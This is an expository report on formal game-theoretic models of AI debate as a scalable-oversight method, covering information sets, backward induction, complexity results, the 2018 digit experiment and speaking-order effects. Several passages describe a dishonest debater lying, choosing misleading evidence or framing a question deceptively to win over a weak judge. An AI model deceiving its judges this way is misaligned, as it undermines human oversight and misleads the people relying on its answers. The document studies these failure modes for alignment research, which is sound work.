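# Perfect and Imperfect Information in Formal Models of AI Debate

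## Debate as a game: who knows what, and when

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems answer the same question and argue about their answers before a weaker judge, usually a human, and each system's reward depends on winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They reasoned that a person who could never answer a hard question alone, or even check a finished answer, might still be able to follow two experts who point out flaws in each other's claims. The method depends on the claim, which they present as empirical, that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

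A debate of this kind is a game in the mathematical sense, with two players, permitted moves and a winner. Games can be classified by what each player knows when its turn comes. Chess players see the whole board, while poker players can bluff because they do not see each other's cards. The usual formal model of debate is like chess, since both debaters can read every earlier statement. Some variants of debate, and some features of real AI systems, make it more like poker, which affects how often an honest debater can expect to win and how much training it needs to reach that win rate.

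### The five steps

Irving and colleagues describe the simplest debate game as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the transcript (the question, the two answers and all the statements) and names the winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to make its own probability of winning as large as possible.

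*AI Safety via Debate* gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line through a very large tree of possible arguments instead of listing every argument for or against either place. If both debaters are strong, the end of that line is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening move was better. Neither debater is assigned to lie, and both may defend the same answer. The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

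Step 2 does not specify whether the second debater hears the first answer before giving its own. In the holiday example, Bob hears Alice's answer first. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, have the debaters choose their answers simultaneously, while Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, has them commit in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. Sornwanee also criticises the 2018 paper for mentioning the zero-sum side of debate without formalising or analysing the game. That is a little harsh, because Irving and colleagues prove a theorem about optimal play before a judge with limited computing time, although they do not write out what each debater knows at each move.

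Kovařík and Carey's model of debate is the closest to chess, but it includes one simultaneous step. Chance first picks a state of the world, which both debaters see along with the question. Each debater then chooses an answer without seeing the other's. After that, they take turns making arguments, and both see every argument. Once the question, the world and the answers are fixed, the result depends only on these arguments, so the argument phase is a game of perfect information. The model reduces the answering phase to a table that lists, for every pair of answers, how the argument phase would turn out under best play.

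### A small debate drawn as a tree

Suppose the question is "Should we interview Eve?", an example Irving and colleagues mention, with her résumé and links to her past work attached. Suppose also that the correct answer is yes. The honest debater says yes, and its opponent says no. The honest debater has time for one argument and the opponent for one attack.

Argument A rests on Eve's past projects, and argument B on the qualifications in her résumé. Attack X casts doubt on the résumé, and attack Y suggests that other people did most of the work on the projects. An attack does considerable harm to the honest debater's case if it targets the argument actually made, and little otherwise. The judge is fallible and does not always decide the same way, so each combination of argument and attack gives the honest debater only some chance of winning. The numbers are invented for illustration.

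| Honest debater's chance of winning | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Argument A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Argument B | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The game can be drawn as a tree. The honest debater first chooses between A and B, and the opponent then chooses between X and Y. This gives four points at which the judge picks either the honest debater or the opponent as the winner, so the tree has eight endings. Each point in the tree, together with the route to it, is a position. Games represented as trees are called extensive-form games.

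At the last four positions, neither debater has a choice to make. The judge's decision there is a chance move, a random event with known probabilities. Farina's MIT lecture notes, *Foundations of extensive-form games* (2024), assign such moves to a fictitious extra player, called "chance" or "nature", who has no aims and follows a fixed probability distribution. After A and X, for example, the honest debater wins with probability 0.9.

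### What a debater can tell apart

The tree so far does not specify what the opponent knows when it picks an attack. If the opponent has read the honest debater's argument, it knows whether it is at the position after A or the position after B. If it has to write its attack before reading the argument, the two positions form one information set, which is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. The branches and the numbers are the same in both cases, but the solutions differ, so the example is useful for comparing visible with simultaneous statements.

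A game has perfect information if every player, when it moves, knows everything that has happened so far. Every information set in the game tree then contains exactly one position. A game has imperfect information if at least one player must move without knowing some earlier or simultaneous move. That can be a move of chance, and the standard example is the dealing of cards. Farina uses Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker in which two players each receive one card from a deck of a Jack, a Queen and a King. A player with the Queen cannot tell whether the other holds the Jack or the King, so those two deals are in the same information set even though neither player has acted yet.

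Players have incomplete information when they do not know the game's rules or payoffs. Suppose the debaters do not know which of two people will judge them. One judge decides as in the table, and the other is far more impressed by qualifications than by projects. The usual treatment, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s, adds a chance move at the top of the tree that picks the judge and that neither debater sees. The honest debater then has two opening positions, one for each judge, in a single information set. This turns incomplete information into imperfect information, provided the debaters know the odds of getting each judge.

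A player has perfect recall if it never forgets what it knew or did earlier in the game. The opponent that writes its attack blind has imperfect information but perfect recall, because it never saw the argument and so hasn't forgotten it. If the honest debater made a closing statement after the attack and could no longer tell whether it had opened with A or with B, its recall would be imperfect. This might happen to an AI system that keeps only the end of a long transcript in view. Formally, perfect recall requires all positions in one information set to share the same record of the player's own earlier moves. Theorists normally assume perfect recall, and Farina notes that solving a game without it can be intractable.

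### Strategies, value and equilibrium

A strategy is a complete plan made before play begins. In *Multi Agent Systems* (2006), a textbook draft, Shoham and Leyton-Brown define a pure strategy as one that fixes a move in each of the player's information sets, and they note that perfect-information games are the special case in which every information set has a single member. The honest debater in the example has two pure strategies, A and B. If the opponent writes without seeing the argument, it has one information set and two pure strategies, X and Y. If it reads the argument first, it has two information sets and four pure strategies: always X, always Y, X after A but Y after B, and Y after A but X after B.

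*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) presents a game of exactly this shape, in which a principal, the person who runs the debate, sets the rule for winning. The game's table has two rows and four columns, but the principal cannot choose all eight values independently. In the example, the opponent's plans "always X" and "X after A but Y after B" must both give the honest debater 0.9 when it opens with A, because they differ only in what the opponent would have done after B, which nobody observes.

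In a mixed strategy, a player chooses at random among pure strategies, with probabilities that the player sets. The honest debater might toss a coin to choose between its projects argument and its résumé argument. The debater's randomness is separate from the judge's chance move, although both appear as probabilities in the same calculation.

The value of the game is the highest probability of winning that the honest debater can guarantee against any reply, using a pure or mixed strategy. The opponent can also prevent the honest debater from doing better than this. Opening with argument A guarantees only 0.3, because the opponent may choose attack Y. The value depends on the information sets as well as on the four numbers. The two debaters' chances of winning add up to one, but subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum without changing either debater's best move.

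A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The pair "argument A" and "always X" is not an equilibrium, because the opponent could switch to Y and cut the honest debater's result from 0.9 to 0.3. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's expected result is the same in every Nash equilibrium, a standard theorem that Kovařík and Carey rely on, so we can speak of *the* value of the game. A game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, gives the textbook case of matching pennies, in which two players each pick a side of a coin. One player wins if the choices agree and the other wins if they differ, so one of them always wants to change any pair of fixed choices. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each side with probability one half. John Nash proved in 1950 that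 every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

### Where information can go missing

In a debate a player can lack information in four places.

- The opponent's move may be out of sight, as when both debaters must make their statements at the same time.
- The opponent's knowledge may differ from the debater's own, a case that Kovařík and Carey model by giving each debater its own imperfect observation of the world.
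- The judge's coin tosses may decide what the judge checks or who wins, which is why Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define a debater's expected payoff as the probability that the judge's procedure comes out in its favour.
- The judge's rule may be unknown to the debaters, who then have incomplete information about what wins.

A debate can have perfect information even if the judge lacks information, because perfect information is a condition on players and the judge is not a player in these models. Players choose strategies to increase their own payoffs. Kovařík and Carey recommend treating the judge as a parameter of the game that helps determine which arguments are legal, when the debate stops and who receives what. If the judge interrupts with questions, they suggest adding it as a chance player with a fixed strategy. In *Avoiding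 Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) also let only the two debaters choose strategies. Their verifier, which formally represents the judge, encodes the rules.

A designer can hide much of the relevant information from the judge without making the game imperfect. In the one experiment that Irving and colleagues ran, two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit and the judge did not. Each debater claimed a digit, and they then took turns revealing single pixels. The judge was an image classifier, trained beforehand on small random sets of pixels and then left unchanged. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, and sided with the right digit 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The judge saw almost none of the image, but the game still had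 perfect information because each debater knew the image, the rival claim and every pixel revealed so far. The researchers could therefore compute the play with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique also used in Go programs, which tries out many continuations from the current position.

Treating the judge as a fixed rule is an assumption that affects the results. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's main example updates its beliefs as though nobody had selected the evidence, and so does the human in Sornwanee's model. A judge who asked why a debater chose to show one pixel and not another would be reasoning about strategies, as a player does. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) contains a model with such a judge, who may also decide to ignore the debate. In that model, a judge with two competing debaters has the same expected error as a judge with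 no debate at all. The model resembles what economists call cheap talk, in which messages have no direct effect on the sender's payoff and so need not carry any information. That assumption does not fit the digit experiment, where a debater could pick a misleading pixel but could not fake one.

### Three views of hidden information

Writers on debate have taken three views of how much the debaters should or can know about each other. The first is that debate should stay like chess, with both debaters seeing everything. The second is that designers should deliberately hide some moves or messages, for example by having the debaters make statements simultaneously, or by letting a debater cross-examine a copy of its opponent that has not seen the later part of the debate. The third is that some information stays hidden from each debater whatever the rules are, because neither can read the other's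 reasoning and both have limited computing power.

These three categories group what has been written and are not declared camps. Irving and colleagues alone supply material for all three. Their basic game has visible, alternating statements. One of their variations has simultaneous statements, which would remove any advantage of speaking first or last but might, they warn, be noisier or harder to learn. They also observe that chess players see the same board but not each other's thoughts, so limited computation gives even chess some of the character of an imperfect-information game. To address this in debate, they propose letting each debater read the other's activations, the internal numerical states of its network, from earlier steps.

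## The case for letting both debaters see everything

The case for keeping debate a game of perfect information, like chess, rests on a theorem. In a finite two-player zero-sum game with perfect information, each player has an optimal pure strategy, and anyone with enough time can find it by working back from the end of the game. A debater then has no reason to randomise and never has to guess what its opponent has done. Because each debater sees the other's moves, a weak judge can also, in theory, settle very hard questions by watching a single short exchange.

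### Working back from the last move

Textbooks often credit the theorem to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 article on chess. Schwalbe and Walker translated the article in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997) and concluded that most modern versions of "Zermelo's theorem" match it only in part. Zermelo left out chance moves and allowed games that never end. His definition of a winning position does lead to the familiar result that in chess either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force a draw. But he was more interested in how long a win takes. He argued that a player in a winning position never needs more moves than the game has positions, and Dénes König found a gap in that argument in the 1920s. Zermelo did not use backward induction. According to Schwalbe and Walker, the earliest proof that uses it seems to be in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book.

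Harold Kuhn proved the general theorem in 1953. It holds for any finite number of players and allows chance moves, which matters for debate because a judge may be unpredictable. The proof below follows Etessami, in *Games of Perfect Information*, a university lecture, but keeps to the two-player zero-sum case. Write v(w) for the honest debater's chance of winning from position w when both sides play as well as possible. Backward induction computes it from the endings upwards:

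- At an ending, v(w) is 1 if the honest debater has won and 0 if it has lost.
- At a chance move, v(w) is the average of the values of the next positions, weighted by their probabilities.
- At the honest debater's turn, v(w) is the largest value among the next positions. Mark a move that leads there.
- At the opponent's turn, v(w) is the smallest value among the next positions. Mark a move that leads there too.

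The marked moves make up one pure strategy for each debater. From every position w, the honest debater's marked moves guarantee it at least v(w), and the opponent's hold it to at most v(w). This is obvious at an ending. Suppose it is true of every position with at most k moves left, and take a position with k + 1 moves left. If it is the honest debater's turn, the marked move leads to the position with the largest value, and by assumption the debater can guarantee that value from there. It cannot get more, because the opponent's marked moves hold it to the value of whichever position it chooses. The same reasoning works with the roles reversed when the opponent moves. At a chance move, both the guarantees and the limits average out to v(w). The tree is finite, so the argument reaches the opening position, where the guarantee and the limit are the same number, which is the value of the game.

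The proof uses perfect information when the opponent marks a separate move at each of its positions. An opponent that could not tell the position after argument A from the position after argument B would have to make the same move at both.

The theorem guarantees that optimal strategies exist, but it does not make them easy to find. Etessami estimates that a chess game has about 200 moves with about five options each, which gives a tree of about 5^200 positions, and a debater that can choose any sentence has far more than five options. Whether the optimal strategies are honest depends on the judge. If the judge falls for flattery, the game still has a value and a pair of optimal pure strategies, but the best strategy might be to flatter.

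### The interview example with visible moves

In the debate about interviewing Eve, the honest debater can argue from her past projects (A) or from her qualifications (B), and the opponent can attack the résumé (X) or the authorship of the projects (Y). Suppose the honest debater speaks first and the opponent hears the argument before responding. After A, the opponent chooses Y, which leaves the honest debater a 0.3 chance of winning. After B, the opponent chooses X, which leaves a 0.4 chance. The honest debater therefore opens with B, and the value of the game is 0.4.

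If the opponent speaks first, it has to raise its doubt before hearing any argument for the interview. If it opens with X, the honest debater answers with A and wins with probability 0.9. If it opens with Y, the honest debater answers with B and wins with probability 0.8. The opponent prefers Y, so the value is 0.8. Both solutions use only pure strategies, as the theorem guarantees. With the same evidence and judge, the correct answer will probably win if the opponent speaks first and probably lose if the honest debater does.

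### What a fast but simple judge can decide

Irving and colleagues prove a theorem about how hard a question a judge can settle by watching a debate in which both sides play optimally. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. H outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no.

With no debaters, the judge H can decide the problems in the class P, those that a computer can solve in polynomial time. With one debater, Alice, who supplies a piece of evidence x, the answer is yes if some x persuades the judge, written ∃x H(q, x) = 1, where ∃ means "there is". This gives the class NP, whose problems have solutions that are easy to check once found. If Bob may reply with a statement y, Alice wins when some x persuades the judge whatever Bob replies, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where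 ∀ means "for every". Longer debates add further alternations of ∃ and ∀.

When the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The proof is short because a standard result in complexity theory does most of the work. For every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time program H and a number of statements n such that the answer to q is yes exactly when

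∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1.

This formula can be played as a game in which Alice chooses the statements marked ∃ and Bob chooses those marked ∀. Backward induction evaluates the formula, because "there is" takes the largest value among the possible choices and "for every" takes the smallest. The value is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false, so Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to 1981 work by Chandra and others on alternating Turing machines.

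Irving and colleagues illustrate such a debate with the problem of counting primes. A computer can test in polynomial time whether a single number is prime. But there are 2^n numbers of up to n bits, and the best method they cite for counting the primes among them takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps.

1. Alice states how many primes there are in the whole range.
2. She splits the range into two halves and states a count for each. The judge checks that the two counts add up to her total.
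3. Bob names the half whose count he says is false.
4. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob names a quarter, and so on until a single number is left.
5. The judge tests that number and names the winner.

Take the numbers from 0 to 15, which include six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and suppose that Alice claims seven.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split | True counts | Half Bob names |
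|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

Alice has to defend the claim that 15 is prime, so she loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but a false total always leaves at least one half with a false count. If she had said six and split it truthfully, every half Bob could name would have had a true count, and he could not have won. For numbers of up to 100 bits, the debate takes 100 rounds, and the judge does a few additions and one primality test.

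The same halving can check a long simulation. Alice gives the final state and the halfway state, and Bob says which half contains the error. Irving and colleagues warn that this fails if the simulation has random steps, because a dishonest Alice could choose the noise so that each step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely.

The PSPACE theorem also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, since Alice and Bob cannot argue about prime counts that neither can work out. A debater with limited power may be unable to refute a false argument in reasonable time. In October 2026, Li and colleagues gave a protocol for such debaters in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. The protocol applies to problems that split into sub-claims, as long as the whole does not depend too delicately on any one of them.

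### Why one line can stand for the whole tree

The judge in the prime debate needs to examine only one number out of sixteen, because Bob wanted to win and could have steered towards any of them. If one of the numbers involved a false claim, he would have chosen it. The judge can therefore treat the line played as evidence about the unexplored branches, provided that both players are strong.

Irving and colleagues draw several consequences for debates in ordinary language. A debate can be short because it follows only one of the many branches that usually make an argument long. Even a long chain of reasoning can take this form if a debater states the conclusion of the first half and lets its opponent choose which half to examine. A debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's points, whereas leaving an argument unanswered in a human debating competition loses marks. A debater who switches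 arguments loses. If Alice drops Alaska for Hawaii after Bob has proposed Bali, she has conceded that Bali beats Alaska. The debate should also continue until one debater resigns because it has nothing to add, even if the judge already feels certain, since the passport problem and the expedited service each reversed a reasonable opinion.

All this depends on the replying debater having seen the statement it answers. Suppose that Bob had to name a half before hearing Alice's split, and that Alice had to split without knowing which half he would name. If her total is too high by one, Alice needs to lie about only one half in each round, so Bob would pick the false half with probability one half. Over four rounds he would catch the lie once in sixteen debates. With numbers of up to 100 bits, his chance would be one in 2^100. When the moves are visible, Bob is certain to win because he can compare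 each of Alice's counts with the truth before he chooses.

The order of the symbols in ∃x ∀y expresses the same dependence, since Bob's y may be different for each x. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) makes this dependence part of the definition of a debate, in which each debater's strategy is a function of the question and every message so far. Gezer follows an older usage in calling such debates "complete-information", but this report calls the property perfect information. When the claim is false, for every strategy of the debater defending it, the other debater must have a strategy that makes the judge reject with high probability. Under this rule, even a judge with a fixed amount of memory, however long the input, can decide every problem in P with a constant number of coin tosses and arbitrarily small error.

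### The digit experiment of 2018

Irving and colleagues tested visible play with the digit game, in which the judge sees only the four or six pixels that the debaters reveal from an image in MNIST, a standard research dataset. The experiment is eight years old and involved no language, but it shows how near-optimal play affects a weak judge. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search rather than with a trained system. Before each move, the search tried 10,000 continuations and scored each with the judge itself, so the debaters knew exactly how the judge would react.

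In the main version, each debater had to commit to a digit before either revealed a pixel, and the judge compared only those two digits. The liar could pick whichever of the nine false digits worked best, which the researchers found by playing out all nine. In a version without precommitment, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong one. The liar could then steer the judge towards a 3 in one line of play and an 8 in another. The table gives the honest debater's win rate.

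| Pixels and first player | Without precommitment | With precommitment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels, honest debater first | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 pixels, liar first | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 pixels, average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 pixels, honest debater first | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 pixels, liar first | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 pixels, average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Every average in the table is higher than the judge's accuracy with random pixels (48.2% for four pixels and 59.4% for six). Without precommitment, however, an honest debater who went first in the four-pixel game did barely better than 48.2%. Irving and colleagues connect this to the theory of short debates, because a debater who declares its claim in advance leaves its opponent fewer lines to refute.

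Some lies still worked, and the judge was especially easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink. Irving and colleagues suspect that this restriction caused these errors. If so, they came from the rules on what debaters could reveal, not from what the debaters knew.

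### How little of the debate the judge must read

A polynomial-time judge might still have a great deal to read, and human judges are expensive. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies how many bits a judge must look at. It treats a question as a function f that gives a yes or a no for every input of n bits. The transcript can be any length, and the judge can look up any bit of it or of the input, choosing each one based on the bits already read. The debate query complexity of f is the smallest number of look-ups that lets the debater with the right answer always win under some debate protocol.

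If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, the judge needs at least log n look-ups (logarithms here are to base 2). A judge that looks up ℓ bits can see at most 2^ℓ different sequences of values, so over all possible debates it can reach at most about 2^ℓ different positions, and these must include all n input bits.

The upper bounds come from writing f as a circuit, a network of logic gates that each combine two inputs. One bound is the circuit's depth plus one, where depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The debaters start at the output and take turns naming the input of the current gate that supports their side, until they reach a single bit of the question, which the judge looks up. The other bound is log(size) + 3, where size is the number of gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, Bob names one whose value does not follow from its inputs, and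 the judge reads the gate's name, its value and the values of its two inputs. This works because Bob sees all of Alice's values before he names a gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it cross-examination, although nobody questions a copy of a debater.

Their main theorem comes from applying the same trick to the judge's own calculation. In a debate for a PSPACE problem, the judge's work fits in a circuit of polynomial size. Alice can simulate this circuit and Bob can point to a faulty step, so the judge needs a number of look-ups that grows only with the logarithm of the circuit's size, which is O(log n). Conversely, a judge that makes O(log n) look-ups can reach only polynomially many places in the transcript, so the debaters can cut it to polynomial length. Such judges can therefore decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, the version of PSPACE in which the judge also gets a polynomial-length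 advice string for each input length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' upper bound on the number of look-ups grows slowly with the difficulty of the problem, and is only 43 for a problem whose circuit has a trillion gates. Their conclusion that an input of a million bits needs only about 20 look-ups, whatever the difficulty of the problem, is too strong, because 20 is log n, their lower bound. The result also assumes unlimited debaters. They list limited debaters as an open problem, along with whether debates between real language models scale in this way.

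Random choices would not reduce the number of look-ups much, since a judge that may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log n − 3 of them if the answer depends on every input bit. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) proves that a judge that tosses on the order of log n coins can decide any PSPACE problem while reading only a constant number of bits of the debate. The two results are compatible because the 1995 figure covers only bits of the debate, while the 2026 figure also includes look-ups in the question itself.

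### The advantage of speaking first or second

Visible moves make the order of speaking matter. In the interview example, the honest debater's chance of winning doubles when it speaks second instead of first. With one statement each, speaking second is never worse than speaking first, because the second debater can always make the statement it would have opened with and may find a better one.

Irving and colleagues extend this to the digit game, where each debater moves two or three times. A debater with a winning strategy as first player can also use it as second player by ignoring the opponent's latest pixel at each turn. The judge sees only the final set of pixels, so their order doesn't affect the verdict. The results are consistent with this argument. In every version, the honest debater did better when the liar went first, by about three percentage points with precommitment and 14 to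 17 without it. In a spoken debate, the order of the statements may itself sway the judge, so the argument does not carry over, and either the first or the second speaker could have the advantage. This is easy to measure by comparing how often each wins.

One remedy is to hold two debates on each question, with the roles swapped, and ask the judge who did better overall. If the two interview debates were judged separately, the honest debater would win 40% of the time in one and 80% in the other, an average of 60%. Each debate would still have perfect information, but the judge would have twice as much to read and compare.

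Another remedy comes from Go, where the player who moves second gets 6.5 extra points, called komi, as compensation. In the interview example, adding 0.2 to the first speaker's chance of winning would bring the honest debater to 0.6 in either order without changing anyone's best move. This requires a judge who gives scores instead of only naming a winner, and Irving and colleagues do not know how to ask people for such scores. They note that noisy verdicts can serve the same purpose if the noise is large compared with the advantage. A fixed compensation also suits only the average question. The digit game would need much more compensation without precommitment than with it, and the right amount may vary as much between questions. Irving and colleagues also suggest simultaneous statements, which remove the order but hide each debater's current statement from the other.

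## The case for simultaneous statements

If the order of speaking can change who wins, a designer can use simultaneous debate, in which both debaters write their statements at the same time. In Irving and colleagues' definition, each debater's statement at step n may depend on everything either debater has said up to step n − 1, but not on the opponent's statement at step n. Both debaters then face the same situation, so neither can gain from going first or last.

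The drawback of simultaneous statements is that debate is no longer a game of perfect information, so backward induction can't solve it. The solution is instead a general Nash equilibrium, which may be in mixed strategies. This is one reason Irving and colleagues state their hopes for honest debate in terms of Nash equilibria.

### The interview example with simultaneous moves

Suppose both sides in the debate about interviewing Eve now write at the same time. As before, the honest debater wins with probability 0.9 if argument A (her projects) is paired with attack X (on the résumé), 0.3 if A is paired with Y (on who did the projects), 0.4 if B (her qualifications) is paired with X, and 0.8 if B is paired with Y.

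If the honest debater always argues A, the opponent does best with Y. But the honest debater prefers B against Y, the opponent prefers X against B, and the honest debater prefers A against X. The game therefore has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

Let p be the probability that the honest debater argues A. Its chance of winning is then

- 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p against attack X, and
- 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.5p against attack Y.

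The opponent will choose whichever attack gives the honest debater the lower probability of winning. One of these probabilities rises with p and the other falls, so the honest debater's guaranteed probability of winning is highest where they are equal. This happens at p = 0.4, where both are 0.6.

Let q be the probability that the opponent chooses X. Argument A then wins with probability 0.3 + 0.6q and argument B with probability 0.8 − 0.4q. These are equal at q = 0.5, where both are 0.6. The opponent can therefore hold the honest debater to a 0.6 chance of winning. The honest debater can also guarantee 0.6, so that is the value of the game.

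| Timing | Honest debater's play | Opponent's play | Honest debater's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater speaks first | B | X in reply | 0.4 |
| Both write at once | A with probability 0.4, B with 0.6 | X or Y with probability 0.5 each | 0.6 |
| Opponent speaks first | B in reply | Y | 0.8 |

The middle value equals the average of the other two only by coincidence. If A won against Y with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, the two visible orders would average 0.70, and the simultaneous value would be about 0.69.

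### Why the simultaneous value lies in between

The ranking of the three values does hold in general. In a debate with one statement each, speaking first and being heard is never better than speaking at the same time, which is never better than speaking second. Write u(a, b) for the honest debater's chance of winning when it makes argument a and the opponent makes attack b. The proof assumes that the verdict depends on the two statements and not on which came first. The three values are:

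- F = max over a of min over b of u(a, b), when the honest debater speaks first;
- T = max over p of min over b of u(p, b), when both speak together, where p is a mix of arguments and u(p, b) is the average chance of winning under that mix;
- L = min over b of max over a of u(a, b), when the honest debater speaks last.

F is at most T because making one argument with certainty is a special case of randomizing over arguments. Whatever a debater can guarantee by speaking first, it can also guarantee when both speak together.

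To see that T is at most L, take any mix p, and let b* be the attack the opponent would open with if it had to speak first. The payoff u(p, b*) is an average of the payoffs u(a, b*), so it is at most their maximum over a, which is L. The opponent can always choose b*, so no mix guarantees the honest debater more than L.

Counting plans gives the same ranking. In the interview example, an opponent that hears the argument before replying has four plans, and an opponent that writes without seeing it has only two of those four. Taking plans away from one side of a zero-sum game cannot harm the other. This version of the argument extends to debates with many rounds. In each round, simultaneous writing prevents the second speaker from seeing the current statement and leaves the first speaker's knowledge unchanged, so it can help but cannot harm whoever would have spoken first.

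None of this favours honesty in particular. A designer who knew which debater was honest would let it speak last, but the debate is meant to find that out. Simultaneous statements remove the disadvantage the honest debater would have if it spoke first, along with the advantage it would have if it spoke last.

### When a fixed argument is still best

Simultaneous statements do not always force the debaters to randomise. Suppose that Eve's projects come with dated records of her own work, so that argument A wins against attack Y with probability 0.85 instead of 0.3. The opponent's best attack on A is still Y, because A would win against X with probability 0.9. The honest debater's best answer to Y is now A, because B would win with probability only 0.8. Neither debater gains by switching, so A and Y form a pure equilibrium. Game theorists call such a cell of the table, which has the lowest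 value in its row and the highest in its column, a saddle point.

With these numbers, the honest debater wins with probability 0.85 whether it speaks first, last or at the same time. Speaking order makes no difference whenever there is a saddle point. If (a*, b*) is a saddle point, the honest debater can guarantee itself u(a*, b*) by arguing a*, even when it speaks first, and its opponent can hold it to u(a*, b*) by attacking with b*, even when the honest debater speaks last. So F is at least as large as L, and since F is never larger than L, the two are equal. Conversely, if F equals L, the best opening argument and the best opening attack are best replies to each other.

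A one-round simultaneous debate therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when perfect players would do equally well speaking first or last. This limits the appeal of simultaneous statements, because whenever speaking order gives an advantage, removing it this way requires the debaters to randomise their arguments.

A pure equilibrium can also be too weak to be useful. In the debate about counting primes, stating the true total is still an optimal pure strategy for Alice when Bob must name a half before seeing her split. But with numbers of up to 100 bits, a guessing Bob would catch a false total so rarely that no training process could detect the advantage of telling the truth.

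### What randomising means for a trained debater

In the interview example, the honest debater's equilibrium strategy is to open with Eve's projects in 40% of debates and with her qualifications in the other 60%. Both arguments are true. A mixed strategy randomizes which argument the debater uses, and this doesn't require any false statements. It could include a lie if the lie persuaded the judge often enough.

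A language model can play such a strategy easily, since it normally produces text by sampling from probabilities. A model that always produced its most likely opening would argue from qualifications, and an opponent that had learned this would attack the résumé and cut the model's chance of winning to 0.4. When the model samples, an opponent gains nothing from knowing that the split is 40 to 60, as long as it doesn't know which argument is coming in this debate.

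Learning the right probabilities is harder than playing them. Against an opponent that splits its attacks evenly, both arguments win 60% of the time, so the honest debater's reward is the same whatever mix it uses. It has a reason to correct a bad mix only if the opponent exploits that mix. If each debater keeps switching to its best reply, the pair can cycle through A, Y, B, X indefinitely, which may change how many judged debates learning takes. Irving and colleagues describe a more worrying cycle that could arise in any form of debate training. Both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one of them returns to lying and wins for a while.

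Simultaneous statements also make the judge's task harder. In half of all debates at the equilibrium of the interview example, the dishonest debater attacks an argument that the honest debater did not make, such as attacking the résumé when the honest debater spoke about projects. The judge then sees no reply to the honest debater's actual argument. A single line of play is weaker evidence about the whole tree of arguments if the debaters could not respond to each other's statements. More rounds help because debaters can respond to earlier statements, but in the last round neither can see what the other is writing.

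### Human debates at OpenAI

An OpenAI team ran into the problem of order when it held debates between people in late 2019. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020, *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*). Most of the later questions came from a book of physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

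Its early debates, in which the debaters took turns writing free text, were far from reliable, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. One problem was that the dishonest debater would control the framework, breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. In the interview debate, the dishonest debater might open by declaring that the only question is whether Eve meets each listed requirement, and then truthfully name two that she doesn't meet. Debates seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack this framework than when it made the constructive case and left the attacking to its opponent.

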